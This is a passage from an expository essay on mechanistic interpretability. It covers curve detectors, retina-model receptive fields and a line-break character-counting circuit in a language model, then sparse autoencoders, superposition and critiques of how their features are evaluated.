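z = b + Σ_i Σ_p w_i(p) a_i(p)

where a_i(p) is the activity of unit type i in the previous layer at position p, w_i(p) is the weight of its connection, and b is a constant. The output is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. (The formula merges two steps of the network and ignores a threshold between them.)

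The previous layer contains simpler, early curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights from an early detector to a full detector with the same orientation are arranged in a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. Suppose the curve has five points, each with a weight of +2 for the matching detector and −2 for the opposing one. A curve that gives all five matching detectors an activity of 1 contributes +10, and the reversed curve contributes −10. A straight line that activates both kinds equally contributes 0.

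This resembles Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that a simple cell adds up a row of inputs. Reid and Alonso had to infer such connections from the timing of spikes, one pair of cells at a time, whereas here the researchers could read every weight. The pattern of weights also rotates with the preferred orientation, so the same explanation applies to the whole family.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues tested their understanding of a circuit by setting the weights of a new network by hand, using the main ideas they had found in the original. The hand-made units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence about how the weights produce the response, because a copy without an essential step would probably have failed. But the copy lacked the originals' tolerance for different colors and textures, and the original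 circuit contains many small weights whose role is unknown.

### What the curve circuit leaves unexplained

InceptionV1's training rewarded correct categories, not curve detection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a companion article, calls it "easy to guess" why detecting curves might be useful. The guess has some support, since later units combine the outputs of curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. This shows how the trained network uses curves, but not that it would have done worse with a different set of units.

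Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network), and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that curve detectors are not an accident of one training run. These networks all learned to classify photographs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of the task.

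One detail shows how little the weights may say about the reason for a response. Curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, an effect the researchers call combing. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible explanations:

- Many curves in photographs have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock.
- The response helps the network to detect fur.
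- Perpendicular lines make the curve stand out from its surroundings.
- Combing is a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

If the last explanation is right, combing is a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. The researchers could inspect every weight in the network, but they still found no explanation clearly better than the others.

The ten detectors also leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Units that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more detectors that were not single units. It is unknown why training gave some orientations their own unit and not others.

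### Round fields from a narrow connection

Changing a network's design and retraining it gives much better evidence about why a field has its shape. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) did this for center-surround fields in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*. They trained networks to sort small grayscale photographs into ten categories, with the first two layers representing the retina and the later ones the brain. They varied the number of channels in the last retinal layer. A channel is a set of units that share one filter and together cover the image, so fewer channels meant fewer units to carry the image onward, like the limited number of fibers in the optic nerve.

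To map the receptive fields, the researchers measured how slight changes to a blank image affected each unit, which is equivalent to using faint white noise. With 32 channels, most fields in the second layer were oriented. With four, two or one, they were center-surround, and most fields in the third layer, the first after the narrow connection, were oriented. When the researchers made two successive layers narrow, to imitate the retina and the thalamus, both developed center-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the number of units grew again.

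Reducing the number of channels limits both the number of units and the number of different filters. To find out which limit produced center-surround fields, Lindsey and colleagues trained a version in which every unit in the "retina" could have its own filter. The fields were still center-surround and fell into on-center and off-center groups, so limiting the number of units was enough to produce them. The network learned to connect its oriented units mainly to center-surround units lined up along their preferred edge, the arrangement Hubel and Wiesel had proposed.

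The depth of the later network had little effect on the shape of the fields, except that a network with no convolutional layers after the narrow connection had fields that varied between training runs and were hard to interpret. Depth did affect what the "retina" transmitted. When many layers followed it, its responses were nearly linear and preserved much of the image. Having few later layers made the responses less linear, and they lost more of the image but made the categories easier to tell apart.

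Lindsey and colleagues predict a similar difference between animals with large and small brains. About half of a primate's ganglion cells are midget cells, which are close to linear, while the most common type in the mouse seems to signal predators overhead. These facts were known before the model, so they support it only modestly. Meister doubts that the retina should preserve as much information as it can. The model still offers one answer, which is that the amount the retina should preserve may depend on what the rest of the brain can do with it.

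Widening the connection changed the fields, so these experiments explain why training produced round fields in these networks. They do not explain why round fields are the best use of a few units. Marr and Hildreth chose a round filter because a single filter for vertical edges would miss horizontal ones. That reason does not account for the networks with four channels, which could have covered several orientations but still developed round fields. The results also do not show that a narrow connection is why animals have round fields. Noise led to round fields in Karklin and Simoncelli's model, and a real optic nerve has both noise and a limited number of fibers.

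### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a circuit in a language model in detail and gives a reason for the form of its features. The circuit predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, and the model studied is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model receives text as tokens, numbered pieces that are often whole words, without information about how many characters each contains. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, only 8 remain, so the model should predict a line break when the next word and its punctuation need 10.

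Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers found ten features whose activity depends on the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells because each is active over a limited stretch of the line and neighboring stretches overlap. The features were hard to label at first because dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and examples of text that activated them did not make the differences clear. The researchers could identify their roles only after testing them on text they had wrapped at known widths, from 15 to 150 characters.

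The features' fields widen as the character count rises, as neurons' fields do when animals estimate numbers. Dictionaries (sets of features) of different sizes gave similar fields, so the widening does not seem to depend on dictionary size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor, but they do not derive the widths. Accumulated error could also contribute. If the model's estimate of each token's length were independently off by about 2 characters, the total would be off by about 4 characters after 4 tokens and 12 after 36.

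The ten features turn out to approximate a continuous curve. When the researchers averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. The explanation for this shape starts from two simpler alternatives:

1. The model could place the counts along a straight line, far enough apart to withstand noise. The pattern for 150 would then have to be far larger than the pattern for 1, and the network repeatedly rescales its activity, which removes much of that difference.
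2. It could give each count its own perpendicular direction. That would take 150 dimensions, which the model also needs for other information.
3. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the patterns similar in size and neighboring counts distinguishable.

Squeezing many points into few dimensions has a side effect. Consider points on a circle, each of which should ideally resemble only its closest neighbors. With five dimensions, one can represent the point at angle θ as

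v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)/√5

The similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is then (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5:

| Separation | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again because five dimensions can represent only the broadest waves. Gurnee and colleagues found the same fall and rise, which they call ringing, in the model's patterns for different counts.

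The curve's shape depends on the model's need to compare the count with the line width, as well as on limited space. If each were a single number, multiplying them would give a result that rises steadily, with no peak where they match. On a suitable curve, a fixed set of weights can shift every count along by the same amount, so that 42 lines up with a width slightly above 42. Most tightly bent curves do not allow this, but the model's curve and the one in the formula do. Dorrell and Whittington's argument about grid cells similarly relies on the requirement that the same weights produce a given step from any starting place.

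The circuit consists largely of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first layer, several heads together estimate the character count, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of four characters and correcting for long and short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Other heads compare it with the line width. It takes several of these, with different offsets, to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

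To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts, which changed the model's prediction of a line break. Removing the six dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Inserting the characters @@ into a line also disrupted the prediction. In records of changes to computer code, @@ can mark a place where the count should restart, and some of the counting heads also responded to it in ordinary text. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

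This answers "why" better than the work on curve detectors did. The training text contains many documents with fixed line widths, predicting them requires a count, and having limited dimensions favors representing that count as a curve. But the argument about dimensions comes from simplified models, and the researchers did not retrain Claude with different text or more dimensions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same curve in models from four other families. A curve that appears under different training data and at different model sizes is less likely to be peculiar to Claude, though this would not by itself identify the cause.

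### What interventions can establish

Researchers who say that a component "counts characters" need a standard for judging this claim about its computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes in the network.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and must say whether the pairs are alike in one respect, both matching or both not matching. A simple algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, then B₂, whether the second does, and answers yes if B₁ equals B₂. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher chooses the part of its activity that should correspond to B₂. If the first pair matches and the second does not, the answer is no. The researcher then replaces the chosen activity with what the network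 produces when the second pair does match. Changing B₂ in the algorithm turns its answer to yes, so the network's answer must change too. In general, the requirement is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm is ω(i). Run gives the resulting values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every intervention in a specified set.

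It is hard to decide which translations to allow. In a network trained on this task, an earlier study could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of units, but it succeeded after rotating the space of the units' activity. Allowing rotations seems reasonable, but with more flexible translations one can find an algorithm in almost any network. Imagine a circuit that computes B₁ and then computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No part of it computes B₂, yet one can recover B₂ from B₁ and the answer, so under a permissive translation the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues do not settle on one class of translations. Most work on language models allows only linear ones.

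Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with the steps between a result and a claim. They want researchers to ask how far any finding depends on the method of measurement, and then to keep five questions apart:

| Question | Why it needs separate evidence |
|---|---|
| Is a unit, a circuit or a whole population the right thing to study? | In prefrontal cortex, researchers can read task variables from the population even after excluding the individually selective neurons |
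| Does the system use the information? | Researchers can decode visual categories from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these predict how people categorize |
| What does the part do? | Briefly silencing a song area in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the song recovers |
| How do the parts depend on each other? | When mice prepare a movement, activity recovers after researchers silence one side of a motor area, but not after they silence both |
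| What stays the same under other conditions? | Some circuits in language models keep their algorithm during training while the components that carry it out change |

Predicting the character count accurately from the model's activity does not establish how the model represents the count or whether the model uses that information. A linear formula predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, but the average activity patterns for different counts lie on a curve. Evidence that the model uses the count came from replacing the pattern for one count with the pattern for another.

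Neither proposal explains why training produced a component. A network that passes the test for causal abstraction would pass it regardless of why training produced its weights. The task matters only when the algorithm matches the network imperfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple algorithm may explain a network better than a complicated one that also reproduces the network's mistakes, for instance if some larger system treats those mistakes as errors to correct. Choosing between the algorithms then requires knowing what the network is supposed to do.

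The last question in the table is the closest to a why question, since a mechanism that reappears in many training runs is probably not an accident. But as with curve detectors, reappearance doesn't show which of the conditions shared by those runs is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change the training setup, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they varied the number of channels. For the character count, they could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without fixed line widths, then look for the counting features in both. The models could be small, because a model with 70 million parameters can learn to predict line breaks in fixed-width text.

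## Sparse autoencoders: a theory of visual cortex used as a method

Gurnee and colleagues found the character-counting features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent another network's activity with a few active features out of many. The sparse autoencoder's training objective is nearly the same as the one Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to derive the receptive fields of simple cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 paper, with Olshausen as one of its four authors, as an early use of this approach on a language model.

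### One pass instead of a search

Let x be the list of activities in one layer of a language model. The autoencoder has two parts, an encoder that turns x into feature activities f and a decoder that turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern of activity that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes

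L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

which, like the 1996 cost, adds a penalty on activity to the squared error. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activities for each input.

Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best activities for each image patch, whereas an encoder learns one set of weights and computes the activities in a single pass. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for preferring an encoder. It is fast enough for very large samples (8 billion in that study), and a search might be "too strong," recovering features that the language model itself cannot extract. An encoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so it should find roughly what such a layer could find.

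### Five features in two dimensions

Why look for more features than the layer has units? The usual answer is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a small network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the best arrangement depended on how often each feature was absent:

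| Each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80 percent of the time | Four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90 percent of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and b is −0.31, the network recovers a single feature correctly but fails for some pairs:

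| Feature | Only feature 1 present: overlap | Output | Features 1 and 3 present: overlap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

With feature 1 alone, the threshold removes all the interference, and larger weights could restore the output to 1. With features 1 and 3 together, the network misses both and signals feature 2, which is absent. No decoder could do better on this input, because the directions for features 1 and 3 add up to exactly the pattern for feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. Such mistakes are tolerable only if they are rare. When each feature is present 10 percent of the time, two or more occur together in about 8 percent of cases, but when each is present half the time, this rises to 81 percent.

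This is a normative explanation like those for the retina. It derives the arrangement from the task, the limited number of dimensions and the statistics of the input, and it predicts how the arrangement would change if features became more common. It also explains why single units are hard to label, since a unit lying along the direction of feature 1 would also respond to features 2 and 5. But the network is tiny, its designers chose the sparse features, and Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. They support their assumption that features are sparse partly by citing Olshausen and Field's work on natural images.

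Mixed units can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to remove superposition by forcing the language model's activity to be sparse, but the units remained mixed. They explain this with a single on-off unit and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the unit fires only in context A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average cross-entropy error of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit fires in both A and B, there are always two equally likely options, and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed unit even without superposition.

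### Predicted and imposed sparseness

Olshausen and Field built sparseness into their program too. Their result was still informative because the learned patterns could have failed to match the maps of simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had made more than thirty years earlier, with no theory of sparse coding in mind.

Nobody has an independent map of a language model's features. The features are units of a second network, which researchers train afterward and which the language model does not contain. This weakens what anyone can infer from finding them:

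1. The penalty pushes an autoencoder toward sparse features whatever activity it receives.
2. Sparse features are therefore to be expected whether or not the language model computes with them.
3. So finding sparse features is not evidence that the model uses them.

The autoencoder alone can still provide one kind of evidence. The sparsity penalty does not guarantee an accurate reconstruction, so if a few features at a time reproduce the model's activity well, the activity has some structure that suits a sparse description. That structure may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

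Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this possibility on networks that had learned nothing. They took transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent pattern.

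For 100 features from each autoencoder, a separate language model wrote a description of the feature based on text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature, and the feature's score measured how well it did. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

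A random network can do well on this test because it still passes on differences between tokens. A feature that responds only to the token "file" is easy to describe and can arise without training. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is 0 bits for one token and 3 bits for an even spread over eight. The spread grew in deeper layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones, an effect of training that the description scores had missed.

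Bricken and colleagues had seen the same difference when inspecting features by eye. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found many features that fired on a single token, and others that they could not interpret because they fired in seemingly arbitrary contexts. The result of Heap and colleagues therefore counts against using average scores as proof that features were learned, but they say explicitly that it does not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

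Good reconstruction is not a reliable guide either, because an autoencoder can reproduce much of the activity without finding the features that generated it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activity by adding up features they had chosen, using 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 percent, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other three recovered almost none, yet still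 reproduced about 67 percent of the variance.

### Evidence from changing the features

An autoencoder is trained only on a layer's activity, not on how that activity affects the model's output. Its features could therefore have no sensible effect on the output, so testing their effects is closer to what Olshausen and Field did when they compared their patterns with recorded cells.

Bricken and colleagues ran such tests on a one-layer transformer whose 512 units they had decomposed into 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. When they subtracted the feature from the layer's activity, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the continuation changed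 to fit the feature's label.

They chose this feature because it was easy to check, so it may not be typical. A broader test used descriptions that a language model wrote from the text that activates each feature. Given only the description, the language model predicted whether the feature makes a particular next token more likely. Its predictions were right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for the transformer's own units, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is better evidence than any description score, because the descriptions were based on the feature's inputs, while the test concerned its outputs.

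Cunningham and colleagues tested whether sparseness itself matters. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob." They also ran the model with another name in place of Bob, copied feature activities from that run into the original one, and counted how many they had to copy before the predictions came close to those for the other name. Sparse features required fewer and smaller changes than principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparseness penalty did not have this advantage. In this task, at least, the penalty led to directions that isolate what the model uses to pick the name.

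However, some intervention tests are too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, while holding parts of them at or near random values. One test, causal editing, swaps some of the features active for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo." A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still predict that its people speak French. On this test, autoencoders whose feature directions were kept close to their random starting points did at least as well as fully trained ones. Descriptions of their features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training.

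Training could still turn each of these near-random directions by up to 37 degrees, because the direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. As much as 36 percent of its squared length could therefore come from training. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for causal editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training at similar settings. In another type of autoencoder, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learned directions therefore matter, although 0.6 is a remarkably good score for random ones.

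Another reason the editing test is lenient is that a further round of training selects which features to exchange, and some combination of the 73,728 available is likely to work. Bricken and colleagues' test is harder to pass by selecting features, because a feature's label has to predict its effect. Korznikov and colleagues did not apply that test to their random versions, and they present their findings as criticism of the usual measures, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

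### Blue squares and Einstein

Even a feature with the right effects may not be a basic part of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

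To check whether a dictionary was complete, they added features to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary lacked something, and if it gets worse, the new feature repeats what others already supply. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure." Adding such features generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

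Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem: they can combine features that could stay separate. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. As in the two-pixel example, the penalty is lower for the single combined pattern, even if the network handles color and shape entirely separately.

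To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original out of five candidates 73 percent of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so they may not capture everything in the Einstein feature.

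### One true decomposition

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic features exists, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the search for a single true decomposition rests on an unexamined assumption. Their argument draws on how biologists explain things:

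1. Mechanisms contain further mechanisms. A firing neuron is a part of a circuit, and the opening of ion channels explains how it fires.
2. No level is the real one. Which level matters depends on whether someone wants to control a system, predict it or understand it.
3. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports such aims, and not by whether it matches a unique underlying structure.

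On this view, it is not a problem that a feature splits into several when the dictionary grows, because the smaller and larger dictionaries may describe the model at different levels of detail.

One can accept all this about levels and still think that some disagreements between dictionaries have a right answer. Descriptions of neurons and of ion channels are compatible because neurons contain ion channels, but the two dictionaries for colored shapes can make incompatible predictions. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, changing the "blue" direction should alter the output equally for squares and circles, and six features are enough to predict every combination. If later layers treat blue squares as a special case, the six-feature dictionary will give wrong predictions for them. An experimenter can find out which is true with the kind of matched intervention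 that causal abstraction requires, and the answer does not depend on anyone's purpose. On this view, the findings on dictionary size are a case of underdetermination, in which reconstruction and sparseness do not settle which features the network uses but other evidence might.

Some evidence also suggests that the features do not depend entirely on the researcher's choices. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and found an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature in the first. Hu and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from 2026, in which individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders, although the subspaces they spanned together were reproducible. If this result holds, a group of features may be a better unit of explanation than a single feature.

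The reply shows that usefulness cannot be the only standard for choosing between dictionaries, because a dictionary is useful for intervention only if its implications for the network's later layers are true. Williams and colleagues could accept this, since they list causal understanding among their aims. The reply does not establish that every network has exactly one correct decomposition.

Sparse autoencoders remain a standard tool. A 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*) presents them alongside transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activity. A transcoder's features therefore have to capture some of what the layer does. These features are still sparse by design, and Korznikov and colleagues have not yet tried their random baselines on transcoders.

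*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a larger change, which is to divide a network's weights, instead of its activity, into components. One of its test cases is Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where the right answer is known, unlike in any language model. Each component should contain the weights for one input feature and zeros everywhere else, because the network barely needs the other weights when only that feature is present. The pentagon should therefore have five components, regardless of the dictionary size a researcher might have preferred.
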